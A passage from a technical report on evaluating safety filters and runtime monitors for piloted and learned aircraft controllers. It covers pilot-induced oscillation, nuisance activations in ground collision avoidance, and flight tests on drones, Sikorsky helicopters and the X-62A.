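Here $K$ is the strength of the response and $K_{\max}$ is its maximum. The pilot ignores the boundary while $t_b$ is longer than $t_{\text{start}}$ and responds fully once $t_b$ is shorter than $t_{\text{full}}$. Gray tried a version based on distance alone but rejected it, because a pilot ten feet above the ground reacts very differently in a slow descent than in a fast one.

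Eight people then flew a simulated light aircraft behind a leader, between an upper and a lower boundary that moved 25% closer every minute. They ranged from fighter pilots with thousands of hours to one person who had flown only simulators. In runs that lasted over a minute, the best-fitting values averaged 2.8 seconds for $t_{\text{start}}$ and 0.3 seconds for $t_{\text{full}}$. With those values, a pilot 30 metres above the lower boundary and sinking at 20 metres per second would reach it in 1.5 seconds and responds at about half strength. At 10 metres per second, the pilot has 3 seconds left and doesn't respond yet.

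A single boundary usually causes no trouble, and Gray stresses that avoiding boundaries keeps pilots alive. Two opposing boundaries can cause an oscillation, because a hard correction away from the floor sends the aircraft towards the ceiling, where the pilot makes another hard correction. In the model, a slightly longer delay or stronger response could turn a damped motion into a rapidly growing one. In the simulator, every subject found the task harder with an added 0.3-second delay, and most runs ended in an oscillation. Subjects who made large control movements tended to fail sooner.

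The evidence for the exact formula is modest. Gray adjusted its four settings by trial and error until the curves matched the pilots' inputs, and calls that matching subjective. The subjects were also in no danger, which may explain why they relaxed the stick after crossing a boundary. The model predicts that they hold it over. Closing boundaries have proved more clearly useful for provoking oscillations. In *Boundary Avoidance Tracking for Instigating Pilot Induced Oscillations* (Craun, Acosta and colleagues, 2013), a simulated evaluation of control systems, they produced oscillations in 42% of cases.

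An optimising or blended safety filter also responds more strongly as a limit approaches, so the pilot and the filter may both pull up near the floor. If together they pull too hard, the aircraft climbs towards the ceiling and both push the nose down. A team can test for this by asking a pilot to track a target inside a narrow altitude band, with the filter on and off, and comparing the pilot's stick movements with the commands that reach the aircraft. None of these studies included a safety filter, so they give a reason to run the test but don't predict its result.

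### Why preventing collisions comes third

Developers of automatic ground collision avoidance put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. According to Skoog, this ranking came out of 22 years of development on a research F-16. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) splits the first goal into three requirements: a recovery must not injure the pilot or overstress the aircraft, must not lead to uncontrollable flight, and must let the pilot intervene.

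A pilot's convenience can rank above the pilot's life in these evaluations because a system can't save anyone if pilots have switched it off. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) reports that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier warning systems or turned them off because of false warnings.

The Air Force tested how late a recovery must start for pilots to accept it. Pilots flew at terrain under varied conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The nuisance budget is the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it can work. Aviation Today (2018) quotes a test pilot who worked on the F-16 and F-35 systems and put this time at 1.5 seconds, based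 on extensive testing. Lyons and colleagues found that an acceptable recovery must be aggressive as well as timely. A gentle pull-up has to start while the pilot still sees no danger.

Ten invented encounters show why the goals conflict. In four of them, the pilot has passed out and only the filter can save the aircraft. Errors in its terrain data and aircraft model make the filter overestimate the time left by 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds, so to succeed it must act while its estimate still shows at least that much time. In the other six, the filter's estimate is exact, and the pilot is alert and would pull up with 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.8 and 4.0 seconds left. If the filter acts before an alert pilot would, that counts as a nuisance activation.

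| Estimated time left when the filter acts | Missed saves (of 4) | Nuisance activations (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2 | 0 |
| 1.0 s | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 s | 1 | 2 |
| 2.0 s | 0 | 3 |
| 3.0 s | 0 | 5 |

No threshold gives zero in both columns. In real flying, alert pilots greatly outnumber unconscious ones. If there were 10,000 encounters with an alert pilot for every one with an unconscious pilot, moving the threshold from 1 to 2 seconds would cause about 13,000 more nuisance activations for each additional life saved. Better predictions improve both columns. If engineers halved the filter's errors, a threshold of 0.85 seconds would save all four unconscious pilots and disturb none of the alert ones.

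Evaluators need separate data on nuisance activations and on protection. During the F-16 tests, pilots flew low over the desert to look for nuisance activations and repeated the flight paths of typical accidents to check protection. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL Concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Flight Testing* reports over 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries.

In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy Architecture*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) did the same on a larger scale without flying. NASA's system for small aircraft prevented 98.45% of collisions in over 60,000 simulated conditions. They then replayed 8,241 recorded flight segments of Cessna 172s, about 3,377 hours of ordinary flying, and found that the system would have activated in 34.05% of the segments, at a rate of two activations per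 flight hour. Most activations came near runways, often during practice landings. Switching off activations in zones around runways had already cut one month's total from 3,482 to 1,819.

Some of those activations were warranted, such as those during practice emergency landings away from any listed runway, and a few came from faulty altitude data. Even so, the rate of two per hour is too high. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours in cruise and a ceiling of one per 10 hours in continuous low flight over mountains. Neither figure covers flying around an airport, but the rate is twenty times the looser one. Most simulated recoveries left a comfortable gap above the terrain, so activating the filter later could probably prevent many nuisance activations with little loss of protection.

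LeClair and colleagues describe the nuisance rate as low in their 53 sorties, totalling 61.3 hours, with an experimental system built on NASA's software. Showing a rate below one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 flight hours, even if no nuisance events occurred.

The strength of the pull-up also affects the trade-off. Autopilots on light aircraft generally command less than 2 g, so the system would have to activate early. LeClair and colleagues report that adding other escape routes, such as left and right turns, may reduce the load factor needed. Trombetta (2016) applied the same idea to heavy aircraft in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*.

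To check the first goal, evaluators can use a risk ratio borrowed from air traffic collision avoidance:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{collisions outside the design} + \text{failed recoveries} + \text{collisions caused by the system}}{\text{collisions without the system}}$$

Suppose 100 aircraft would have crashed without the system. With it, 10 crash in situations it does not cover, 3 crash despite a recovery and 2 crash because of one. The ratio of crashes with the system to crashes without it is then 0.15. This ratio gives every crash the same weight, but regulators do not, and LeClair and colleagues want a much lower probability for collisions that the system causes than for those it fails to prevent.

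### What changes when a network flies

Several of these measures depend on a human at the controls. A Cooper-Harper rating describes how hard a pilot has to work to make up for an aircraft's faults, and workload and trust ratings also describe a person's experience, so evaluators cannot collect them from a neural network. They can still collect all three from the people on board, but the ratings then describe supervising the network and filter rather than flying the aircraft through the filter.

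Oscillation remains a danger, because a network can respond late or too strongly, just as a pilot can. Evaluators can measure the size and frequency of the motion, whether it grows, and how often the filter reverses its command, instead of using a pilot's rating. Gray's timings describe people, so a team can't assume that a network begins to respond 2.8 seconds from a boundary. The network may not respond at all if its training didn't penalise going near one.

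The idea of a nuisance changes most when a network replaces the pilot. The nuisance budget was based on human comfort, but a network doesn't get annoyed or switch the filter off, so only the effect on the mission remains. Evaluators can measure that effect by recording how often and how long the filter acts, how much it changes each command, and whether the network still completes its task. They can also run a copy of the network in simulation from the recorded state to see whether it would have recovered without the filter, although the result depends on how accurately the simulation models the aircraft. DARPA reports some differences between simulation and flight when learned controllers first flew the X-62A, so that gap is also worth measuring.

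Repeating test points matters more with a learned controller. Colonel James Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, says in Prince's *The AI Test Force* that a learned system given the same task twice may produce two completely different outcomes. A network with fixed weights and no built-in randomness gives the same output for the same input, but no two flights supply exactly the same inputs. One clean run is therefore weak evidence, and evaluators need the spread of margins over many runs, including the smallest.

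Valpiani's evaluators also check, first in simulation and then in flight, whether learned controllers follow the Air Force's rules for human pilots. This partly replaces a test pilot's judgement that an aircraft behaves sensibly, but it works only for written rules. A safety pilot's unease about a manoeuvre that breaks no rule is still worth recording, and may help the team identify a missing rule.

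## Flight tests on drones and research aircraft

Engineers can use small drones and slow research aircraft for tests that would be too risky in a fighter, such as pushing a safety filter to its limit or pairing it with a controller they know to be faulty. The table lists six such test programmes. NASA Armstrong, in California, and NASA Langley, in Virginia, are two of the agency's research centres. Only the Collins-Boeing tests and the Air Force quadrotor tests used learned controllers.

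| Programme | Aircraft | Primary controller | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace and Boeing, 2021 | Cessna 208 Caravan | Neural network that plans avoidance routes | Switches between the network's plan and a backup plan |
| NASA Armstrong, 2017 | Small drone | Waypoint-following autopilot | Several monitors, each with its own recovery |
| NASA Armstrong, 2022–23 | Two Sikorsky helicopters | Test pilots and preplanned routes | Same architecture, one research function at a time |
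| NASA Langley | Small drones | Unassured autopilot | Risk assessment that triggers a contingency action |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Indoor quadrotors | Neural networks and one conventional controller | Optimising |
| Caltech | Racing drone | Human pilot | Blended |

### A network's plan and a backup plan

The neural network in the Collins-Boeing tests planned routes and did not move the control surfaces. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how it was trained to fly around one other aircraft, the intruder, and return to the original course. It learned by trial and reward in a two-dimensional simulation, over about a million encounters, or three years of simulated flying. The simulated aircraft could turn at no more than 3 degrees per second, although a real Caravan can manage 5. This margin was meant to ensure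 that the real aircraft could follow any route the network produced.

Sending the network's commands straight to the flight controls proved unreliable and caused oscillations. The team instead had the network fly each encounter in the simple simulation, then converted the simulated path into waypoints for the aircraft's existing controller. Each plan takes less than 60 milliseconds to compute and has 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, which cover 24 kilometres at 60 metres per second. A monitor can therefore inspect the whole manoeuvre before the aircraft begins it.

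In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most failures, the aircraft had started so close to the intruder that the conflict was probably inevitable. A second planner might therefore not have helped. Osipychev and colleagues still considered the failure rate too high for the network to fly without a monitor.

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows how Collins's monitor fitted in:

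1. The test aircraft receives the intruder's position over ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, and a detect-and-avoid function raises an alert.
2. The network and a separate backup planner each produce an avoidance plan.
3. The monitor predicts the intruder's path, and the path the test aircraft would fly under each plan.
4. It assesses the separation under each plan and selects one.
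5. Another program, the executive, sends the selected plan to the aircraft.

This switching filter chooses between plans that last several minutes instead of between momentary commands. It has more time to choose than a filter that enforces an altitude floor, and it depends more on predicting the other aircraft. An intruder that turned after the monitor had chosen could make both plans unsafe. The network's training didn't cover that case, because the simulated intruder never changed course.

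The test aircraft was a Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that Chidambaram (2024), in *Airspace Autonomy*, calls Boeing's autonomy demonstrator. It flew in 2021 from Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake, Washington. A second real aircraft acted as the intruder.

Cofer lists four test conditions. The aircraft met at various angles with everything working normally, and they also flew encounters with a moving weather cell to avoid. In a third condition, the system replanned during the encounter so that the monitor's assessment extended further ahead. In the fourth, the test aircraft flew with an intentionally defective network, to see whether the monitor would reject its plans. Collins Aerospace had also simulated a defect in its earlier taxiing demonstration, where it reports that the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

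Cofer doesn't report how many encounters the flights included, how often the system switched to the backup plan, or how often separation fell too low. The flights are therefore evidence that the whole chain can run on a real aircraft against real traffic, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Osipychev and colleagues describe results for an intruder crossing from the left, crossing from the right, approaching head-on and flying the same course. The Caravan's controller followed the planned route in all four cases, correcting for differences between the simple simulation and the more realistic aircraft. These appear to have been simulator runs, since the team left the flight data for a later paper.

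### A formal check of the same planner

Marabou, a verification tool, checks a whole range of inputs at once, rather than one encounter at a time as testing does. It either finds an input that breaks a stated condition or proves that none exists. According to Cofer, engineers from Collins and Boeing applied it to the collision-avoidance network and found that the network did not always turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum separation distance of 2,000 metres.

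Marabou could not analyse a complete encounter, so the engineers examined the moment when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart and asked whether the network's next turn would bring them closer. If both fly at speed $v$, the distance $d$ between them changes at the rate

$$\dot{d} = v\,(\cos\alpha - \cos\varphi).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the angle between the intruder's heading and the line from the test aircraft to the intruder. The angle $\varphi$ is between the test aircraft's heading and the same line, after the turn that the network commands. The distance between the aircraft shrinks if $\varphi$ is smaller than $\alpha$. For example, if the intruder is off to the right and the two courses converge by 1 degree, the network must command a left turn of at least 1 degree in the next second to keep the distance from shrinking.

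The network could turn the aircraft by at most 3 degrees in that second. If the headings differed by more than that, its choice could not change whether the distance grew or shrank, so the engineers looked only at smaller differences. They tried intruder directions from straight ahead to straight behind. For every direction, Marabou found cases in which the network let the distance fall below the minimum although another turn would have prevented it. The network probably failed in these cases because training seldom put the aircraft in such positions.

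The network would have many chances to correct itself after one of these violations. At 60 metres per second, a 3-degree difference in heading brings the aircraft together at about 3 metres per second at most, so at that rate a collision would be more than ten minutes away. A plan also consists of hundreds of turn decisions, so one poor decision does not necessarily ruin it.

The engineers specified what the network should do in six kinds of encounter, and in five of them Marabou found inputs that made it do something else. They also tested its sensitivity to small errors at five sample points. At one of them, changing each angle by no more than 3.6 degrees, with similarly small changes to the other inputs, could switch the command from a strong left turn to a right turn. A noisy position report could make an aircraft with this network weave from side to side. The one clean result Cofer reports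 is that the network always turned away when both aircraft flew in the same direction and were less than 2,750 metres apart.

The network they checked had 64 neurons in each of its two hidden layers, whereas Osipychev and colleagues describe one with 256, so the findings may not hold exactly for every version. They still show why the monitor checks the predicted separation and not the network itself. A monitor that predicts both paths accurately would reject a plan that brought them too close together, even if nobody had known about the flaw in the network.

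### Several monitors on one aircraft

An aircraft may need separate monitors for terrain, traffic and a geofence, and two of them may trigger opposite manoeuvres at once. NASA Armstrong built its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture to resolve such conflicts. In the first phase, each monitor watched for one hazard, had its own recovery controller and did not coordinate with the others. A separate software component, which the designers named the "moral compass", selected which recovery controller would fly the aircraft.

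In flight tests that began in 2017, a small drone followed waypoints near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog gives an example of the software resolving a conflict by passing control from the waypoint follower to the geofence monitor and to ground collision avoidance. The primary controller was a conventional autopilot, so the flights tested how the software chooses between monitors, not how it supervises a neural network. Skoog does not report how many flights were made or how many recoveries failed.

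The later design selects the monitor whose hazard has the most severe consequence. For an unpiloted drone, Skoog classes a mid-air collision as a loss of life and a collision with the ground as a loss of property. Keeping a comfortable distance from other traffic is only a matter of good behaviour. If the drone could avoid another aircraft only by hitting a hillside, it would therefore hit the hillside. In a piloted fighter, that crash could also kill someone, so engineers would have to rank the hazards again.

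The rule is simple to state and test. It also avoids the mistake that Neogi and colleagues warn about, letting a moderate risk outweigh a catastrophic one. But because the rule ranks risks by severity before likelihood, a false traffic alert could take priority over a real obstacle. Reliable traffic detection therefore matters to ground avoidance as well.

For the second phase, NASA chose the HQ-90, a 103-pound drone with a wingspan of nearly 15 feet. The design added traffic avoidance, functions that choose a landing site or return the drone to base, and checks on the health of the monitors. NASA moved some of the work to simulators during the pandemic. Skoog's slides present the HQ-90 tests as plans, so the slides provide no flight evidence beyond that from the small drone.

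### The same architecture on full-size helicopters

NASA later put the architecture on two Sikorsky research helicopters, an S-76B and an S-70 Black Hawk. Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues (2024), in *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS*, report 23 missions and 71.7 flight hours between March 2022 and October 2023. Most of the work was on two programs for avoiding other aircraft. The architecture mainly connected these programs to the helicopters and flew both helicopters to the same place at the same time. Only one research algorithm was active at a time, so these flights did not test the rule for choosing between monitors.

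Two tests on the S-76B helicopter involved ground avoidance. The software checked several escape paths, including climbs and turns to either side, against a terrain map with points about 10 feet apart. It was designed to act when the last usable path was about to meet the terrain. In one test, the helicopter descended towards Long Island Sound at 90 knots and an angle of 7 degrees. The other used a simulated 3,000-foot wall. Two tests can demonstrate the function on a full-size helicopter, but they are far too few to estimate how often it would fail.

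The helicopters' noses also pitched up and down by 5 or 6 degrees about every five seconds. NASA's software had to bring two helicopters to a meeting point within three seconds of the planned time, so it commanded more speed if a helicopter was late and less if it was early. A helicopter changes speed by tilting its nose, so each correction caused it to pitch. In a headwind, the commands could reach the helicopter's speed limits, which kept the oscillation going. Baccheschi and colleagues report that the crew found the motion objectionable and disconnected the automation only a few times. Retuning the software reduced the oscillation but did not eliminate it.

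A safety monitor did not cause this problem, but a filter could have the same one because it also sends commands from outside the flight control system to an aircraft that takes time to respond. Each command may be reasonable but arrive at the wrong moment. NASA did not have a detailed simulator of the helicopter until shortly before the final test phase, and the team found most of the problems during final software checks or in flight.

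Sikorsky's control system protected the helicopters from errors in NASA's software. It met level A, the highest software assurance level, while the research software was written to level D. This arrangement let NASA change its software quickly between flights. The helicopters' safety record is therefore evidence for Sikorsky's system as well as for NASA's.

### Managing risk instead of guarding a limit

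NASA Langley's onboard system for small drones estimates during flight how dangerous it would be to continue. If necessary, it starts a contingency action automatically or leaves that to the remote pilot. The system is based on runtime assurance principles and runs independently of the autopilot, which the designers do not assume to be safe. Ancel, Young and colleagues describe it in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (2022). Langley has since flight-tested such functions as a step towards autonomous drone operations over cities.

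Unlike a geofence or an altitude floor, a risk manager can compare the risks of actions that are all within limits. Suppose a drone's battery is weakening. Flying home would take it over a busy road with a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing power there, while landing at once in an empty field would probably break the drone and hurt nobody. An ordinary filter would let it fly home because doing so breaks no limit, but a risk manager could choose the field.

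The drawback is that the decision depends on estimates that are harder to verify than a height. If the true chance of losing power were 1 in 10 million, the same choice would wreck a drone for little benefit. The main difficulty for evaluators would be checking the risk model rather than the complex learned controller. A flight in which the software lands the drone on command shows that it can carry out the landing, but it would take many more flights, or good data on how batteries and other parts fail, to show that it chooses to land at the right time.

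### Quadrotors standing in for spacecraft

In Air Force Research Laboratory tests, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) flew quadrotors along scaled-down spacecraft paths in a netted room, as described in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*. The networks were trained to inspect as much of a satellite as possible using little fuel, but their training did not enforce the safety limits. An optimising filter was added afterwards to stop the inspecting spacecraft from hitting the satellite, straying more than a kilometre from it, exceeding 1 metre per second along any axis, or approaching too quickly.

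The speed limit tightened as the inspector approached the satellite, and was about 0.3 metres per second at a distance of 50 metres. The networks' commands would often have taken the inspector over the limit, so in one run the filter intervened frequently. It kept the simulated inspector within its limits and saved fuel, but it also pulled the orbit inwards, and the network did not inspect every point.

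The team made nine runs. In six, the quadrotor followed a path that the computer had already simulated, and neither the network nor the filter received the quadrotor's actual position. These runs help operators see what a network would do, but the filter could not protect the aircraft without that information. In the other three runs, the controllers received the quadrotor's measured position and speed, and only one of those runs combined a network with the filter.

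The most revealing runs used a conventional controller that steered straight at the satellite. With simulated data, the filter stopped the simulated spacecraft at the 10-metre limit, but the quadrotor tracing its path strayed slightly past that limit. With measured data, the simulated spacecraft also crossed the limit, then settled around the boundary instead of continuing to a collision. It did so because the barrier condition, $\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$, requires $h$ to increase when it is negative, so the filter pushes the vehicle back towards the safe set.

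Dunlap and colleagues propose a barrier condition that allows for disturbances. In *A ROS Package for UAV Run Time Assurance with In-the-Loop Reachability*, Llanes and Coogan present open-source drone software that combines barrier functions with a calculation of the states a drone might reach. The software works with either a learned controller or a human operator.

Measured data also changed how a network behaved. Without the spacecraft filter, the network's thrust commands chattered as it reacted to noise, and after one orbit the quadrotor began to drift towards the wall of the room. The laboratory's own filter, built from a model of the quadrotor, intervened to prevent a crash. It also had to intervene in the only run that combined the spacecraft filter with both a network and measured data. The spacecraft filter's design was not at fault, because it was designed to protect an imaginary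 satellite, not to avoid the wall.

Dunlap and colleagues conclude that the network and filter can work together despite noise, and that minor improvements would assure safety in all scenarios. The first conclusion is fair for one run, but the second seems too confident because a limit was broken and so few tests included feedback.

### Stopping a racing drone at a geofence

In Caltech's tests, Singletary and colleagues used an early version of the blended design to keep a racing drone inside a box-shaped geofence while a human pilot flew it at about 100 kilometres per hour, much faster than the inspection quadrotors. All sensing and computing took place on board. In a demonstration that preceded the F-16 work, the drone stopped from over 100 kilometres per hour without crossing a vertical boundary.

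A filter that acted only at the fence would fail this test. At 100 kilometres per hour, a quadrotor tilted back far enough to brake at 1 g needs about 39 metres and almost three seconds to stop. It must begin tilting even earlier, since turning the drone takes time. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that the filter can predict a braking manoeuvre on a real aircraft. Singletary and colleagues present the quadrotor flights as earlier evidence that blending works, before its use on a fixed-wing aircraft. The flights did not test the filter with a network's commands.

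### Why engineers introduce faults on purpose

A flight in which the primary controller behaves well leaves most of the filter untested, because the monitor never has to detect a bad command and the backup never has to fly. The flight would look the same if the filter were unable to intervene. If the Boeing network failed in 2% of encounters, as it did in simulation, there would be a 67% chance of flying twenty encounters without a failure. Flying a defective network can test detection, switching and recovery on the first run.

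Normal flights are still needed to show how often the filter interferes with a good controller. The defective-network flights can't show this, because in them the filter is supposed to reject the controller's plan. The two kinds of flight also need separate counts, so that successful normal flights aren't counted as successful interventions.

The difficulty of the test also depends on which fault engineers choose. A monitor can easily catch a network that steers directly at an intruder, but a turn that is one degree too small near the minimum distance is much harder to catch, because the monitor's prediction error may be larger than the mistake. To measure the monitor's sensitivity, engineers could make the fault gradually smaller until the monitor began to miss it. They could also make the controller reverse its commands rapidly, as the spacecraft network did with noisy data, instead of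 pushing steadily towards one limit.

A defect in the network leaves the rest of the system working, but in the Collins-Boeing design both planners and the monitor rely on the intruder's reported position. If that position were wrong, the backup plan could be as dangerous as the network's, and the monitor might approve either one. Cofer's four conditions do not include this failure, and testing it would require false position reports, preferably with a simulated intruder.

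### What does not carry over to a fast, heavy aircraft

A quadrotor can stop and hover, so its filter can end a recovery almost anywhere with enough clear air, but a jet has to keep moving. A jet flying straight towards a geofence at 200 metres per second needs about 1.4 kilometres to turn parallel to the fence in a level 3 g turn. Each second it spends rolling into the turn adds up to 200 metres. A filter proven with a stopping manoeuvre would therefore need a new backup controller, safe set and flight tests before it could be used on a jet.

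A buffer that is generous for a drone can be too small for a jet. Skoog describes a ground-avoidance test in which a small drone flew at 45 knots with a 100-foot buffer. The drone would take 1.3 seconds to cover that distance. A jet at 200 metres per second would cover it in 0.15 seconds, which is less time than many aircraft would need to begin a recovery.

The inspection quadrotors had even more time, at least in the spacecraft problem they were imitating. The simulated thrusters could change the spacecraft's speed by only about 0.08 metres per second each second, less than 1% of the acceleration of gravity, so stopping from 1 metre per second would take about 13 seconds. The filter made at least 2.5 decisions per simulated second, so it could correct its command more than thirty times while braking. A jet pulling out of a dive may lose its safety margin after one late decision. It also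 has to rely on its own sensors, whereas motion-capture cameras in the room tracked the quadrotors from outside.

The Caravan flights are the closest of these tests to supervising a learned controller on a larger aircraft. They involved two real aeroplanes, radio position reports and a flight controller that had to follow the chosen plan. But the manoeuvres were gentle. At 60 metres per second, the fastest turn in the network's simulated training requires about 18 degrees of bank and a load factor of only 1.05. A filter on a fighter may have to reverse a steep bank and pull several g within seconds. The fighter's response also changes with speed, and the g-load can itself endanger the crew.

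## A barrier-function filter flown on an F-16 against a human pilot

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a blended safety filter, which they call Guardrails, on the X-62A, a fast jet. The filter enforced a load factor limit, an altitude limit and a geofence, first separately and then together, while the pilot tried to break them. The team flew 14 test points, each a planned manoeuvre under set conditions, and reports success on all of them. The X-62A can fly under full software control, but a human pilot was the primary controller in every test.

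### From the stick to the control surfaces

The X-62A first flew in 1992. Its computers can change how it responds to the stick so that it imitates other aircraft. According to Casem's *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* (2021), a later upgrade added the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation (SACS). SACS lets AI software or an operator on the ground fly the jet with a safety pilot on board (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft*). Only one X-62 exists, so all the Guardrails results come from a single airframe.

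A command from the pilot took five steps to reach the control surfaces:

1. The pilot's stick requested a pitch rate and a roll rate.
2. Software converted the pitch rate into a load factor, the quantity that Guardrails works with.
3. Guardrails received the aircraft's state from SACS and blended the requested load factor and roll rate with those of the backup controller.
4. SACS converted the blended load factor back into a pitch rate. The roll rate needed no conversion.
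5. Lower layers of the flight control system moved the control surfaces.

In the simplified flight model given earlier, a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second at 200 metres per second, with the wings level, corresponds to about 2.8 g. Requests that the filter did not change still went through both conversions, so an error in either could have changed how the aircraft felt to fly. Guardrails did not control airspeed.

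If the filter failed, the aircraft's own safety trips or the safety pilot could still end the test. These backups made it reasonable to let a pilot push against the limits of an unproven filter. Prince quotes Colonel Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant, as saying that the X-62A can test "very low-maturity software solutions" without really putting the crew at risk.

### The eight-state model

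Guardrails predicts the aircraft's motion from eight numbers: bank, pitch, heading, north position, east position, altitude, roll rate, and load factor. Its model treats the aircraft as a point mass in still air, assumes zero angle of attack and sideslip, and has no equation for how airspeed changes.

The two commands act on the model through first-order lags:

$$\dot{N}_z = \frac{u_z - N_z}{\tau_z}, \qquad \dot{P} = \frac{u_P - P}{\tau_P}$$

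Here $u_z$ is the commanded load factor and $N_z$ the actual one, $u_P$ is the commanded roll rate and $P$ the actual one, and the two $\tau$ values are time constants. In each time constant, the actual value covers about 63% of the remaining distance to the command. With a time constant of half a second, a jet at 1 g that receives a 4 g command would reach 2.9 g after half a second and 3.6 g after one second, then keep approaching 4 g without exceeding it.

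A real F-16 is much more complicated than the model. Singletary and colleagues defend the model by citing work in which filters with even simpler models protected drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots. They write that the same theory "may be employed" to give practical assurances for the full aircraft. This could plausibly lead to a guarantee, but they don't work out how large the model's errors could be on the X-62A before the guarantee fails.

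### The backup turn

The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn away from the geofence, to the left or right, whichever is shorter. Because it holds altitude, it can also keep the aircraft between a floor and a ceiling. The bank angle $\phi^*$ determines the load factor and the radius of the turn:

$$N_z^* = \frac{1}{\cos\phi^*}, \qquad R = \frac{V^2}{g\tan\phi^*}$$

A jet flying straight at the fence stops getting closer once it has turned 90 degrees. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, this takes about 18 seconds. At 75 degrees of bank, it takes about 9 seconds, because the load factor rises from 2 to 3.9 g and the turn radius shrinks from 2.4 to 1.1 kilometres.

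Singletary and colleagues don't give the exact backup controller, but they describe one that would behave similarly. It rolls towards the chosen bank angle and reduces the bank as the turn nears completion. It starts with the load factor needed for level flight at the current bank, then adds corrections if the aircraft is off its target altitude or its nose is above or below the horizon. The team tuned the controller using simulation and pilots' comments on how it felt.

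The backup set consists of states in which the aircraft has completed the half-turn. This works in these tests because the fence is a single straight line, so the aircraft can then fly away from it indefinitely. Inside a closed fence, it would eventually reach the opposite side. The design also assumes that the aircraft is banked less than 90 degrees, so it does not cover recovery from inverted flight.

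Leaving wind out of the model matters more for this turn than for a short pull-up. A steady wind of 10 metres per second towards the fence would carry the aircraft about 185 metres during the first 90 degrees of a 60-degree banked turn. The filter measures the aircraft's position continually but would underestimate its future drift, so a fence with forbidden airspace just behind it would need a buffer.

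### Limiting load factor

Singletary and colleagues first had Guardrails hold the load factor between 0.2 and 4 g to avoid pilot discomfort and prevent safety trips. This was a modest range for the aircraft. The USAF Test Pilot School's *VISTA Software Enabled Control Overview* gives limits of +6.8 and −2.44 g for the simulation system that the jet carried before its upgrade.

The pilot pulled hard on the stick, requesting far more than the 4 g limit. Guardrails never commanded more than 4 g, but the measured load factor briefly exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g.

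Guardrails enforced this limit with a clamp, which replaces any command above 4 g with 4 g and any command below 0.2 g with 0.2 g. It does not predict a recovery or use the blending weight $\lambda$. In the simplified model, a clamp is enough. The first-order lag gives

$$N_z(t) = e^{-t/\tau_z}N_z(0) + \left(1 - e^{-t/\tau_z}\right)u_z$$

for a constant command, so the load factor is always a weighted average of its starting value and the command. If both are within the limits, the average is too.

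The real aircraft overshot because its response is more complex than a first-order lag. If it behaved like a spring with a damping ratio of 0.7, a typical value for a well-damped system, it would overshoot a change in command by about 4.6%. A step from 1 to 4 g would therefore peak at about 4.14 g.

Singletary and colleagues suggest remedying the violations by either clamping the command slightly inside the limit, for example at 3.8 g, or treating load factor as a state to protect and giving the filter a better model of the response. Clamping is simple but leaves less load factor for recoveries, while protecting load factor as a state makes the filter more complicated. The team accepted small violations to keep the design simple, which seems reasonable for a 4 g comfort limit but not for a limit at which the structure might fail.

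This test therefore provides little evidence about barrier functions, but it does show that a clamp works on the X-62A to within a fraction of a g. The limiters on the XQ-58A clipped the network's commands in basically the same way.

### Holding an altitude floor and ceiling

The next test had a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The team wanted Guardrails to enforce both limits without abrupt changes in load factor, to restrict only motion towards the limits, and to leave the pilot some control at all times.

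The pilot started just under 21,000 feet, climbed to the ceiling and kept trying to push through it. At about 100 seconds, the pilot pitched the nose down, and $\lambda$ quickly fell to zero, which returned full control to the pilot. The pilot then did the same at the floor. Just before 300 seconds, the aircraft pitched up and away, and $\lambda$ fell again. The aircraft stayed between the floor and the ceiling throughout.

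The blending weight also stayed below 1, so the pilot always kept some control. By the blending formula, a weight below 1 means that the predicted clearance $h_I$ stayed above zero. These two results describe the same measurement, so they don't count as separate successes.

While the pilot pushed against the limits, the aircraft bounced gently up and down, most visibly between about 250 and 300 seconds. Singletary and colleagues attribute the bouncing to changes in $\lambda$, which made the commands alternate between the pilot's request and the backup controller's correction.

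In the earlier worked example, a pilot who steadily requests 0.5 g ends up about 80 metres above the floor. If the aircraft sinks 10 metres below that height, the filter commands about 1.1 g and pushes it up. If it rises 10 metres above that height, the filter commands about 0.9 g and lets it sink. The aircraft would bounce like a weight on a spring, taking about 20 seconds per bounce with those settings. The bounce dies away if the filter responds early to the sink rate, but a delay in the aircraft's response can keep it going. The X-62A's settings were different, so the example explains the kind of motion but not its size or period.

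The team could have reduced the bouncing by making $\lambda$ rise more sharply near the limit, or by choosing a stronger backup manoeuvre. It did neither because leaving the pilot adequate control there was a high priority. That choice might suit a pilot flying briefly near a floor better than one who has to fly along it for several minutes.

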